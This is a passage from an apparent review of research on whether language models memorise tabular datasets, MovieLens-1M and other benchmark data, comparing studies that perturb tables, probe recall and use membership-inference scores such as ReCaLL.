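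Each prompt contained 20 completed rows and one row without its label. The researchers drew the 20 rows at random but kept the labels in the same proportions as in the whole table.

### Four versions of the same rows

Small changes to a table's wording or digits barely affect how well its columns predict the label, but they can stop a model from recognising a row. Bordt and colleagues therefore presented every table in four formats. The table shows the first row of Iris in each format, with one of its five values per line:

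| Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sepal_length = 5.1` | `sepal_length = 5.2` | `Length of Sepal (cm) = 5.21` | `X1 = 2.65` |
| `sepal_width = 3.5` | `sepal_width = 3.4` | `Width of Sepal (cm) = 3.43` | `X2 = -2.76` |
| `petal_length = 1.4` | `petal_length = 1.3` | `Length of Petal (cm) = 1.30` | `X3 = 4.69` |
| `petal_width = 0.2` | `petal_width = 0.2` | `Width of Petal (cm) = 0.19` | `X4 = 4.33` |
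| `species = Iris-setosa` | `species = Iris-setosa` | `Kind of Flower = Setosa` | `Y = 0` |

- **Original.** The names and values are those of the CSV file, and the instructions name the dataset.
- **Perturbed.** The researchers changed single digits, aiming for a change of about 1 per cent, and replaced names and identification numbers with ones that do not occur in the table. The instructions still name the dataset. Iris has only one decimal place, so its changes are larger. A petal length of 1.4 became 1.3, a change of 7 per cent.
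- **Task.** Starting from the perturbed rows, the researchers renamed the columns, rewrote categories ("United-States" became "USA") and gave numbers two decimal places. The instructions describe the task without naming the dataset, though for Iris they still contain the word "Iris".
- **Statistical.** Column names become X1, X2 and so on, categories become numbers, and every column has the same average and spread. In the Iris rows that the paper prints, the direction is also reversed, so that a sepal of 5.1 cm becomes 2.65 and a shorter one of 4.6 cm becomes 5.54.

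In the statistical format, a model can no longer use what it knows about flowers, such as that setosas have small petals, so it has to find the pattern in the 20 examples.

### What the changes cost

These are the shares of labels that GPT-4 predicted correctly on nine of the ten tables:

| Table | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (memorised) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
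| Adult (first rows memorised) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Diabetes (memorised) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Wine (memorised) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Iris (memorised) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| ACS Income (new) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| ICU (new) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| FICO (new) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| ACS Travel (new) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Bordt and colleagues report an average loss of 6 percentage points from the original to the task format on the memorised tables. Altering digits and identifiers alone led to an average loss of 4 points, mostly because of Titanic. The other four tables lost an average of 1.5 points. The four new tables in the list lost nothing and ended about a point higher in the task format than in the original.

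Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that predicts from a weighted sum of the columns, scored 0.79 on Titanic, 0.86 on Adult, 0.78 on Diabetes, 0.98 on Wine and 0.97 on Iris. GPT-4 beat it on the original Titanic and Iris data but on none of the new tables. Someone who tested only well-known tables could therefore have concluded that GPT-4 was often as good as a trained statistical model.

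Removing names and natural scales lowered scores far more than altering digits did. GPT-4's score on ACS Income dropped by 20 points between the task and statistical formats, and its score on ACS Travel fell to about chance. Spaceship Titanic was an exception, and Bordt and colleagues suggest this is because its invented passengers and column names had never given the models any useful knowledge.

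About 76 per cent of the people in Adult earn at most $50,000, so a program that always gives this answer scores 0.76. GPT-4's 0.81 is only slightly better, and its 0.63 in the statistical format is worse. Gorla and Puduppully likewise found that Tabula-8B's median improvement over always choosing the most common label was close to zero on tasks with two or more named categories.

### From a fall in accuracy to memorisation

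Bordt and colleagues conclude from the contrast between the two groups of tables that memorisation inflated the scores. The evidence is strongest for Titanic. Logistic regression and the more flexible gradient-boosted trees reached 0.79 and 0.80, so age, sex, fare and the other columns probably do not contain enough information for GPT-4's score of 0.96. GPT-4 must have memorised what happened to individual passengers. When the researchers replaced the names and altered the digits, its score dropped to 0.82, close to those of the two statistical methods. GPT-4 could have learned who survived from published passenger lists and biographies as well as from the CSV file, but it could reproduce most of the file's rows exactly, which links its memory to the file.

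On the other tables, a fall in accuracy is a poor indicator of memorisation, because a model can memorise a table without using it to predict labels, and its accuracy may then barely change when the data are altered. GPT-4 had memorised much of Diabetes, but altering the digits lowered its accuracy by only one point, and it did worse than logistic regression on the original data. GPT-3.5 could reproduce most Titanic rows, yet it predicted survival with an accuracy of only 0.81, which fell to 0.78 on the perturbed data. The prompts in this experiment wrote rows as "feature = value" text and asked for a prediction, which may not have triggered recall of the CSV file in either model.

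Accuracy can also fall without any sign of memorisation. Bordt and colleagues sent the same prompts to two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. Llama's accuracy on FICO fell from 0.69 in the original format to 0.63 in the task format. This drop was as large as GPT-4's average loss on the memorised tables, but their tests on two other Llama models had found no memorised rows of FICO. The drop may be partly chance, since each score has a standard error of 0.01 to 0.02, or the new column names may have suited Llama less well.

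Llama's score on Adult fell from 0.78 on the perturbed rows to 0.72 on the task version, although no open model in the earlier tests could complete a random row of this table. On ACS Income, which resembles Adult, the same change lowered Llama's score by one point. The model therefore seems to have benefited from something specific to Adult, though not necessarily from memory of its rows. It may have learned from many tutorials how Adult's columns relate to income.

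GPT-4's result on Wine also fits this explanation. It lost one point when the researchers altered the digits, and another eight only when they renamed the columns and stopped naming the dataset. If GPT-4 had been matching rows it remembered, the altered digits should have caused most of the drop. Knowledge of the typical values for each type of wine would survive small changes in the digits but might depend on the model recognising the dataset. However, Wine has only 178 rows, and GPT-4 did slightly better in the statistical format than in the task format.

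In a stricter version of the experiment, the tester would first find out which rows the model can reproduce and then alter the whole table. If memory had raised the score, accuracy should fall mainly on those rows. Making the same alterations to a similar new table, as with Adult and ACS Income, would show how much of the loss comes from the new format.

### Prices before and after the training cutoff

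Dates make it possible to separate seen from unseen data without altering anything. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions with training data up to 2021, the values of a financial series on 20 consecutive days and asked for the next day's value. The instructions named the series and the year. The error is the distance between the prediction and the real value as a percentage of the real value, so a prediction of 101 for a price of 100 has an error of 1 per cent. The researchers counted errors above 2 per cent as 2 per cent, so that a few very bad predictions could not dominate the average. The last column gives the error from simply repeating the previous day's value:

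| Series | GPT-3.5, 2020 | GPT-3.5, 2022 | GPT-4, 2020 | GPT-4, 2022 | Previous day, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar to yuan | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Dollar to euro | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| NASDAQ | 0.65 | 1.35 | 0.07 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| MSCI World | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Netflix | 0.68 | 1.58 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.47 |

For 2022, both models did worse than repeating the previous day's price. For 2020, GPT-4's average error on the NASDAQ was 0.07 per cent, or about 7 points on an index of 10,000. Nobody can forecast a stock index that precisely, especially in a year when the NASDAQ sometimes moved several per cent in a day. Some years are easier to predict than others, and the paper gives the previous-day error only for 2022, so GPT-3.5's smaller differences between years are less conclusive, but GPT-4's are too large to be explained this way.

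This is in effect a prefix-suffix test, with the 20 known values as the prefix. It works so well because a model could infer very little of a price series from the surrounding data. Most columns in an ordinary table are easier to predict.

### Leaving out one class

In another test that leaves the data unaltered, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, removed every row of one class from a table, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the rest, and asked it to label the removed rows. With Iris, for example, the prompt might contain only setosa and versicolor flowers, and all the flowers to be labelled would be virginica. A method that learns only from the examples must get every answer wrong, and all eight statistical methods in the comparison did. Claude correctly labelled almost all the rows of Iris and of a breast cancer table, and a large share of those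 in Wine and in a table of banknotes.

The researchers treat this as direct evidence of memorisation and left the four tables out of their main experiments, but the model could also have inferred the missing label. The columns and classes were both named with numbers, and the instructions in the main experiments told the model that labels are integers starting from 0. A model that sees only the labels 0 and 1, followed by rows that resemble neither group, might reason that those rows belong to class 2. This would work best on tables whose classes are easy to tell apart, such as Iris and Wine. Testing Claude on a newly generated table with three well-separated classes would show how often it finds the missing label without having seen the data before.

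### Learning from numbers alone

Bordt and colleagues also wanted to know how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could learn a rule that they could not have known beforehand. They generated rows of random numbers and a hidden list of weights, one for each column. The label is 1 if the weighted sum of a row is at least zero, and 0 otherwise:

```
y = 1 if x1*z1 + x2*z2 + ... + xd*zd >= 0, otherwise 0
```

Suppose two columns have weights 1.0 and −0.5. The row (0.9, 0.2) has the weighted sum 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the label 1. The row (0.4, 1.2) has the weighted sum 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the label 0. The model sees only rows and labels, in the statistical format. Since the researchers generated the data themselves, no model could have memorised them.

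They compared the models with logistic regression and with the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar example. With two columns and 20 examples, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well as both. All of them got worse as the number of columns grew, but the language models did so faster. When the researchers fixed the number of columns at eight and added examples, GPT-3.5 hardly improved. GPT-4 improved steadily and matched the nearest-neighbour method at 200 examples, but logistic regression was still better.

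On ACS Income, which has ten columns, GPT-4 scored 0.77 in the task format with only 20 examples. The synthetic results suggest that it could not have learned this much from the rows alone, and its score of 0.57 in the statistical format supports this. Bordt and colleagues conclude that much of the performance on new tables comes from general knowledge of the world.

Garnelo and Czarnecki found the same weakness in a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had to label all the test rows in a single response, with no tools. On the 11 tables they kept, Claude's performance was on average only about 42 per cent of the way from that of always choosing the most common label to that of the best statistical method. To test the effect of width, they replaced the columns of 31 datasets with varying numbers of new ones, each a randomly weighted sum of the originals. Claude was the only one of nine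 methods whose accuracy fell as columns were added. From about 16 columns, it did no better on most of the tables than always choosing the most common label. A model that can run code could avoid the problem by fitting a logistic regression.

The researchers also put the correct label into the table as one of up to 60 columns, and Claude found that column and copied from it almost perfectly. A few-shot prompt can therefore leak an answer even when the table is too wide for the model to learn anything else from it. With only two columns, Claude's answers agreed with the nearest-neighbour method at 91 per cent of the points tested. On Iris, a model that behaves this way would score well just by using the label of the closest example.

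### Knowledge from names, learning from examples

The four formats change several things at once. Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, varied the column names and the answers in the examples separately. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to predict numbers from up to three columns in three tables, which covered the price of used cars, the cost of health insurance and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programmes. The prompts contained 10, 30 or 100 examples in one of three forms:

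- **Named.** The columns have their real names, such as "Mileage", and the instructions say what the model must predict.
- **Anonymised.** The columns are called "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and so on, and the model must predict an "Output".
- **Randomised.** The real names remain, but random numbers replace the correct answers in the examples.

The named car prompt states that every car is a Toyota or a Maserati. A new car with a city fuel economy of 16 is therefore very likely a Maserati, and one of the examples lists such a car at $95,595. The anonymised prompt contains only the information that a 16 and a 0 go with 95,595.

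Examples with randomised answers gave the worst predictions, and adding more of them made the predictions even worse, so the models were learning from the answers in the examples. Random labels had done little harm in Min and colleagues' classification tasks, but Nafar and colleagues think the models relied mainly on prior knowledge in those tasks, which hid any learning from the examples.

Named prompts generally beat anonymised ones. To measure the difference, the researchers calculated how much of the error the names removed for each prediction:

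```
gain = (error without names - error with names) / error without names × 100
```

If an insurance bill is $10,000, and the model predicts $14,000 without names and $11,000 with them, the error falls from $4,000 to $1,000, a gain of 75 per cent. The median gain was largest with 10 examples, and by 100 examples the two prompts did about equally well. With 10 examples, GPT-4 and the other models also tended to beat two standard statistical methods, which caught up with 100. On the admission table, the gain was close to zero, and without examples the models mostly did no better than always predicting the average.

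None of this measures memorisation of a table, since a model can benefit from a column name such as "Smoker Status" through general knowledge alone. Nafar and colleagues do suspect contamination, because adding anonymised columns improved the predictions even where those columns were statistically unimportant. The exception was the admission table, which they consider the least likely to be in the training data. This is weak evidence, because they compared only three tables and the admission table's columns are so closely related that extra ones could add little.

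Their results imply that memorisation tests comparing named and anonymised prompts are most sensitive with few examples. With 100 examples, a model can learn from the rows what it would otherwise need from its training, and the difference in results disappears.

### Older and newer tables compared

More recent evidence comes from Grushina, Temirkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *LLMTabBench*, who tested GPT-4o-mini and three Qwen3 models on 24 well-known tables and eight published after October 2024, the latest date they assume for the models' training data. Every task had two possible labels. The scores are AUCs, here for ranking positive rows above negative ones. The language models received no examples. TabPFN, which learned from artificial tables and so cannot have memorised real ones, received 16:

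| Model | 24 older tables | 8 new tables | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.728 | 0.664 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.640 | 0.587 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.733 | 0.657 | 0.076 |
| TabPFN, 16 examples | 0.767 | 0.693 | 0.074 |

The language models scored lower on new tables than on old ones, but TabPFN's score fell about as much, so the drop probably comes from the new tables being harder rather than from memorisation of the old ones. Grushina and colleagues conclude that contamination is not the main reason for the models' good results. With only eight new tables, the comparison cannot rule out a smaller effect. It also depends on the version of TabPFN. In the paper's appendix, a newer version's score falls by only 0.043, while GPT-4o-mini's falls by 0.067.

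Adding examples raised the scores on both old and new tables. With 64 examples, GPT-4o-mini gained 0.065 on the old tables and 0.066 on the new ones, and Qwen3 14B gained 0.068 and 0.095. If the examples had mainly helped the models recall memorised tables, the gains should have been larger on the old ones. Most of the gain on the old tables came from the first 16 examples.

The researchers also removed the column names and the task description. Without examples, this lowered the three larger models' scores on the old tables by 0.10 to 0.14. With 64 examples, it lowered them by only 0.02 to 0.03. As in Nafar and colleagues' experiment, examples largely replaced the knowledge the names had supplied.

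To test for memorisation directly, the researchers then gave the models only a table's name. Qwen3 14B could describe 11 of the 24 old tables and list their columns, and GPT-4o-mini could do so for three. For these tables, the researchers hid individual cells and asked the models to fill them in from the rest of the row. The clearest sign of memorisation was on Adult, where GPT-4o-mini filled in 53 per cent of the cells correctly, compared with 38.5 per cent for random guesses drawn from the same columns.

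This is weak evidence that the model memorised rows, because the columns of Adult depend on each other. Someone whose relationship is "Husband" is married, so a model can fill in the marital status without having seen the row. The researchers also describe a comparison with a copy of the table in which they shuffled each column separately, but shuffling destroys these connections as well as the original rows.

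Some of the low scores are just as hard to interpret. On a table of breast cancer samples, Qwen3 14B filled 1 per cent of the cells correctly, while random guessing would have got 38 per cent right. A model that understood the task but remembered nothing should have scored much closer to 38 per cent, so Qwen3 14B probably did not give usable answers. Grushina and colleagues count the score as no sign of a leak. The paper's description of the test mentions no worked examples, which could have shown the model what to do.

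## Recalling the MovieLens-1M film ratings dataset

Recommender systems predict which films, books or products a person will like. When researchers build them from language models, the model may have seen the answers in training, the same problem that arises when predicting labels in Adult or Titanic. In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) looked for the most widely used test data and found MovieLens-1M in 17.2 per cent of the papers at one leading conference in 2024 and 22 per cent at another. They then measured how much of it nine models could reproduce.

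### Three files and two prompts

MovieLens-1M contains 1,000,209 ratings by 6,040 users of a film website. GroupLens, the research group at the University of Minnesota that runs the site, distributes it as three files. Here is one row in the form of each, with an invented user and rating:

```
movies.dat    1::Toy Story (1995)::Animation|Children's|Comedy
users.dat     52::F::25::15::99999
ratings.dat   52::1::4::975000000
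```

The film file lists each film's number, title and genres. The user file lists each user's number, gender, age group, occupation code and US zip code, and this row describes a female scientist aged 25 to 34. The rating row records that she gave film 1 four stars and when she rated it.

A model can learn the film titles without seeing the dataset, since they match those on IMDb, the public film database. The film numbers also appear outside the three files. According to GroupLens' *ml-32m README*, which describes a later and larger version of the data, the film numbers in that version are the ones used on the MovieLens website, where film 1 is Toy Story. GroupLens anonymised the user numbers, so "user 52" has no meaning outside the dataset.

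For films and users, Di Palma and colleagues' prompt began "You are the MovieLens1M dataset" and told the model to return the exact value for a number, or "Unknown". Two worked examples followed, each a number with its real record, and then the number under test. For ratings, a similar 2-shot prompt asked for the next film in a user's history. The models ran at temperature 0. The researchers scored each file by its coverage:

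```
coverage(file, prompt) = records the model returns correctly / records in the file
```

The formula for coverage includes the prompt, so the same model can have a different coverage with a different prompt. A film counted as correct if the title matched exactly, whatever the genres. A user counted only if all four details matched. A rating counted if the user and film ID numbers matched, whatever the stars or the time.

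### Results by model

The table gives the coverage of each file in per cent. The last column comes from a separate test and gives the percentage of users for whom the model's first film recommendation was right.

| Model | Films | Users | Ratings | First recommendation right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.76 | 16.52 | 9.37 | 28.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.47 | 17.38 | 8.92 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.47 | 13.34 | 7.17 | 3.2 |
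| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.09 | 15.30 | 8.32 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.01 | 15.81 | 6.83 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.65 | 5.84 | 2.08 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 13.59 | 3.82 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.68 | 13.26 | 6.22 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.93 | 10.98 | 6.49 | 2.2 |

The paper also gives a memorisation rate of 12.9 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B. This is the average of the model's three coverages, and the comparable figure for GPT-4o is 35.6 per cent, not 81. The paper gives an average of 5.82 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, but its own table gives 7.04.

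GPT-4o's film score is strong evidence of memorisation. The model named about 3,136 of 3,883 films from their numbers alone, whereas a model that knew every title but not the numbering would get about one right by guessing. The two examples in the prompt hardly help, because the title of film 1 does not reveal the title of film 2,000. But the score does not show which text GPT-4o memorised. It could have learned the numbers from the film file, a later version of the dataset or tutorials that use it.

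The results by popularity suggest that the film file was not the only source. GPT-4o recalled 89 per cent of the most popular fifth of films and 64 per cent of the least popular fifth, while Llama 3.1 405B recalled 20 and 6 per cent respectively. The file lists each film once, however many people rated it, so the difference must come from other texts that mention popular films more often, or from familiar titles being easier for the models to produce.

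### Choosing the prompt with the highest score

Di Palma and colleagues tried zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to reason before it answers. They chose few-shot as the best for extracting the dataset, but they give no scores for the other two, so readers can't tell how much the examples helped. The few-shot prompt also contains the usual chain-of-thought phrase, "Let's think step by step", so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two methods.

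Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026) report error rates for a different task in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, which asked for lists of 50 recommendations. With a zero-shot prompt, about 71 per cent of the lists were too short or contained repeats, and in about 6 per cent of cases the model did the wrong task. With examples, it mistook the task less often, but 44 per cent of the lists still had duplicates. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the output ran out of space after about 26 items. These figures measure how well a model follows instructions rather than what it remembers.

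Picking the best-scoring prompt is reasonable if the aim is to avoid missing memorised data. But a score is the sum of remembered and guessed answers, and a prompt can raise either. Suppose a tester tries two prompts on 1,000 records from a dataset and 1,000 matched controls:

| Prompt | Correct, dataset | Correct, controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 20 | 280 |
| B | 400 | 250 | 150 |

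Prompt B has the higher score, but prompt A gives better evidence of memorisation. In an extreme case, a tester who chose by score alone might well have picked the repetition prompt of Cooper and colleagues, which scored 70.1 per cent on members and 70.6 per cent on non-members.

Luck also tends to inflate the best prompt's score. If a model guesses 1 per cent of records correctly, an average prompt gets five of 500 right, but the best of 100 such prompts would typically get about 11. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on some records and reporting its score on others.

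The length of the prompt matters too. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) counts a text as memorised if it is longer than the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly, because a long prompt could itself contain the answer. A single film title would fail this criterion, but GPT-4o's result as a whole would pass easily, since one short instruction with two examples produced more than 3,000 titles.

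### Letting a model write the prompts

In a follow-up from the same group, *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026) automated the search for prompts. They gave Llama models five example records and had them write 100 candidate prompts. A program scored each prompt by exact matches on part of the dataset, and the best ones became the starting point for improved versions. The researchers repeated this at different temperatures.

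Llama 1B's best score for films was 18.1 per cent, compared with 1.93 per cent for the handwritten prompt, and Llama 3B's was 26 per cent, compared with 2.68 per cent. Temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9 worked best. The successful prompts included examples and clear instructions, such as to list the title and genre separated by a comma. Guessing cannot explain a gain this large, so the handwritten prompt had failed to elicit most of what these small models could recall.

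This weakens the comparison between models in the 2025 paper. With an optimised prompt, Llama 3B recalled a larger share of the films than Llama 3.1 405B had with the handwritten one. Di Palma and colleagues concluded that larger models memorise more, and Colacicco and colleagues' 3B model generally beat their 1B model. But the differences in the 2025 table also reflect how well the handwritten prompt suited each model.

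Colacicco and colleagues also looked for memory in the model's internal states, without asking it to produce a record. They wrote true statements, such as "Toy Story is in MovieLens-1M", and false ones about invented films such as "Storymanji". They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, on 80 per cent of the statements. The training method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses no labels and searches for a direction in the activations that gives consistent answers to a statement and its negation.

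On the remaining statements, the probe was right 92 per cent of the time for films, 51 per cent for users and 53 per cent for ratings, where chance is 50 per cent. A variant did about the same. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may only separate real titles from invented ones. A better set of false statements would use real films released after GroupLens published the dataset in February 2003. A model with general knowledge of films but not of MovieLens would have no easy way to tell the two groups apart.

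### User numbers and rating histories

The 2025 paper's figures for users are hard to believe. According to its table, Llama 1B gave the complete details of about 663 users, including their zip codes, but only 75 film titles, even though the titles are familiar words that appear in many places and the user details are codes attached to anonymous numbers. User coverage also barely depends on model size.

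The automatic prompts recovered fewer than 0.1 per cent of users from the same two models, or at most six people. The models mostly repeated the input or made up plausible numbers. Colacicco and colleagues report the older scores, 10.98 and 13.26 per cent, beside their own but do not explain the difference. A search over many prompts should not do a hundred times worse than one handwritten prompt, so the two studies may have scored the answers differently. Scoring each column separately would help to settle this, because gender, age group and occupation have only 294 possible combinations, some of them common, whereas a correct zip code is much harder to guess.

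Colacicco and colleagues suspect that models cannot recall these rows because the models split numbers into meaningless pieces. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 reproduced whole rows of numbers from the Diabetes table. The user file may occur less often in training data than the film titles do.

The ratings prompt has a similar problem, because as printed it gives only a user's number before the missing film. At temperature 0, a model gives one answer to each prompt, so this prompt could recover at most one rating for each of the 6,040 users, or 0.6 per cent of the million ratings. The reported coverages of 2 to 9 per cent imply that the real prompts contained more, such as the user's previous film, or that the count included repeated answers.

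Chance could also produce such scores. The average user rated about 166 of the 3,883 films. If any film in the user's history counted as correct, a film picked at random would be right 4.3 per cent of the time, and a popular film more often. Only the exact next film in the file would be hard to guess.

He, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, giving models all but the last film in a user's history and asking for the missing one. Llama 8B was right about 0.03 per cent of the time, Mistral 0.18 per cent and GPT-OSS 120B 0.22 per cent. A random choice among the roughly 3,700 films not yet in a typical user's history would also be right about 0.03 per cent of the time. The higher rates amount to correct answers for perhaps a dozen users, and a model could reach them by predicting what people tend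 to watch next. These results give little reason to think that the models memorised individual rating histories, although the test did not include GPT-4o.

### Recall and the quality of recommendations

In their recommendation test, Di Palma and colleagues hid a fifth of each user's films. A zero-shot prompt named the dataset, listed the rest of the user's films and asked for 50 more. GPT-4o's first suggestion was among the hidden films for 28 per cent of users. For the best standard recommender, trained on the ratings, the figure was 4.1 per cent.

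The researchers report that within each family of models, those with higher recall also gave better recommendations, and they warn that memorisation may be inflating the results. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between film coverage and correct first recommendations is about 0.77. But Llama 3.3 70B recalled half as many films as Llama 3.1 405B and gave better recommendations, while GPT-4o mini recalled more films than Llama 3B and gave worse ones. Larger models also tend to be better at most tasks, which could produce the correlation even if memorisation had no effect on the recommendations.

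It is also unclear how recalling film numbers would help, since the recommendation prompt contained titles and asked for titles. Remembering which users watched which films would help a great deal, but Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest ratings coverage of the nine models and the third-best recommendations. To find out whether memorised data raises scores, researchers have to control what data a model is trained on.

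### Leaking the data on purpose

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, trained a copy of Vicuna-7B, an open model, on a random tenth of MovieLens-1M that included part of the test data, and left the original model unchanged. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the old ones fixed. They built the same recommender on each version and compared the AUCs, here the probability that the system ranks a film the user liked above one they did not.

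For a recommender called BinLLM, they split the test into user-item pairs that were in the leaked sample and pairs that were not. They did the same with a dataset of book ratings from Amazon:

| Dataset | AUC after leak, leaked pairs | AUC after leak, other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.96 (up 29.3%) | 0.76 (up 2.6%) |
| Amazon-Book | 0.91 (up 11.1%) | 0.83 (up 1.0%) |

If the extra training had mainly taught the model about people's tastes in films, both groups should have improved about equally. The large gain on leaked pairs shows that memorised answers can raise a recommendation score, which the correlation in the 2025 paper could not establish.

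One of the paper's examples is much less convincing. Given a user's list that included the first two Star Wars films, the original model suggested "Raiders of the Lost Ark", while the contaminated one correctly gave "Return of the Jedi". Zhang and colleagues call this verbatim regurgitation, but anyone who knows the series could have given the same answer.

Contamination sometimes lowered scores. When Zhang and colleagues mixed the leaked tenth of MovieLens-1M with six times as much data from unrelated datasets, such as music tags and news clicks, four of seven recommenders did worse on MovieLens-1M than before. On the Amazon books, this mixture lowered BinLLM's AUC from 0.82 to 0.75 and raised a weaker system's from 0.72 to 0.77, reversing their order. A model may therefore have seen the test data even if its benchmark score is ordinary or low.

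The mixture had little effect on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. Its AUC fell by 1.4 per cent on MovieLens-1M and rose by 1.5 per cent on the Amazon books, changes that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues argue that real leaks would do at least as much harm as they measured, because LoRA changes fewer weights than full training. This holds only if the model trains on the same data in both cases. In ordinary pre-training, the leaked ratings would be a tiny part of the text, and the model might retain much less of them.

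## Using the effect of added text as the test: ReCaLL and CoDeC

The tests described so far used worked examples to help a model answer, and any effect on its recall was a complication. ReCaLL and CoDeC measure the effect of added text to detect training data. Both compare a text's log-likelihood on its own with its log-likelihood after other text, because added text tends to lower the log-likelihood of training data more than that of unseen data. They score a given text instead of asking the model to write one, so they need the model's token probabilities.

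### ReCaLL

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RECALL*, a different group from the one behind the Bayesian account of in-context learning, proposed a score for single texts. The tester first collects a few texts that the model cannot have seen, for example because they appeared after its training ended, and joins them into one prefix. Every text under test gets the same prefix. The tester then computes the log-likelihood (LL) of the text alone and after the prefix, and divides:

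```
ReCaLL(x) = LL(x after the prefix) / LL(x alone)
```

Log-likelihoods are negative, so a ratio above 1 means that the prefix made the text less probable. In the paper's example, a member's log-likelihood falls from −3 to −4, a ratio of about 1.33, and a non-member's falls from −3 to −3.3, a ratio of 1.1. A higher ratio means the text is more likely to be a member, but the tester still has to choose a cut-off.

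The formula also gives higher ratios to texts that were probable to begin with. If the prefix lowers a text's log-likelihood by 0.3, the ratio is 1.1 for a text that starts at −3 but 1.3 for one that starts at −1. Memorised texts usually start closer to zero, so their ratios would be higher even if the prefix lowered every text's log-likelihood by the same amount.

Xie, Wang and colleagues tested ReCaLL on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages in which the members are old and the non-members are newer than the models. They used AUC, in per cent, to measure how well the score ranked members above non-members; guessing gives 50. Averaged over six models, ReCaLL reached 90 to 91, while the best competing method, Min-K%++, which uses only the least probable tokens, reached 75 to 76. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of non-members, ReCaLL found only about one in six members.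 The reported scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried prefixes of one to 12 texts and kept the best result.

### How much depends on the prefix

The 12 candidate texts for the prefix came from WikiMIA's own non-members, which the researchers then left out of the scoring. Kim, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*, object that a tester who doesn't yet know which texts are members could not pick such a prefix. They repeated the test with 12 texts chosen in different ways. These are the average AUCs over the same six models, by length of the tested text:

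| Prefix | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known non-members | 87.5 | 88.9 | 78.7 |
| Random mix of both | 68.9 | 73.5 | 66.3 |
| Known members | 24.1 | 25.1 | 43.8 |
| None (Min-K%++) | 75.0 | 75.6 | 75.1 |

With a randomly mixed prefix, ReCaLL did worse than the method without a prefix. With members as the prefix, the AUC for the shorter texts was far below chance, so the score still separated the two groups but ranked them in reverse. Xie, Wang and colleagues had reported that a prefix of members barely changed the log-likelihood of either group.

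The reversal suggests that ReCaLL partly measures how well a text fits the prefix. Recent Wikipedia passages may lose less likelihood after other recent passages, and old ones less after other old ones, even if the model has memorised none of them. This is an inference, but other results support it. A simple text classifier that doesn't use the language model separated WikiMIA's members from its non-members with an AUC of 98.7, compared with 95.2 for ReCaLL, so the two groups differ in ways unrelated to memorisation. On two other collections split by date, ReCaLL beat the classifier by about one point or less.

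The source of the prefix also matters. For 32-token passages, ReCaLL's AUC on one model was 88.2 with prefixes from WikiMIA's own non-members, 83.3 with other recent Wikipedia text, 73.4 with recent arXiv papers and 72.4 with recent GitHub code. Min-K%++ also scored 72.4 without a prefix.

ReCaLL loses most of its advantage when members and non-members come from the same sources. On MIMIR, which draws both groups from the same parts of the Pile, its average AUC was between 53 and 57, and other methods did no better than about 59. Kim and colleagues built a similar test from passages used early in OLMo 7B's training and others not yet used, and ReCaLL scored 50. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) excluded ReCaLL from its comparison because the version in MIMIR's code uses non-members from the evaluation set as the prefix, which leaks some of the answers.

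In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members of the open OLMo 2 models on quality, date and vocabulary, and removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. The best of 15 methods that need no labelled examples reached an average AUC of 68. When they mismatched the two groups, some AUCs moved by up to 42 points. A high score on an unmatched collection is therefore weak evidence that such a method detects memorisation.

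*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates probabilities for models that do not provide them, then compares a text's log-likelihood after a prefix of members with its log-likelihood after a prefix of non-members. This comparison separated members from non-members better than a non-member prefix alone, but it requires known examples of both.
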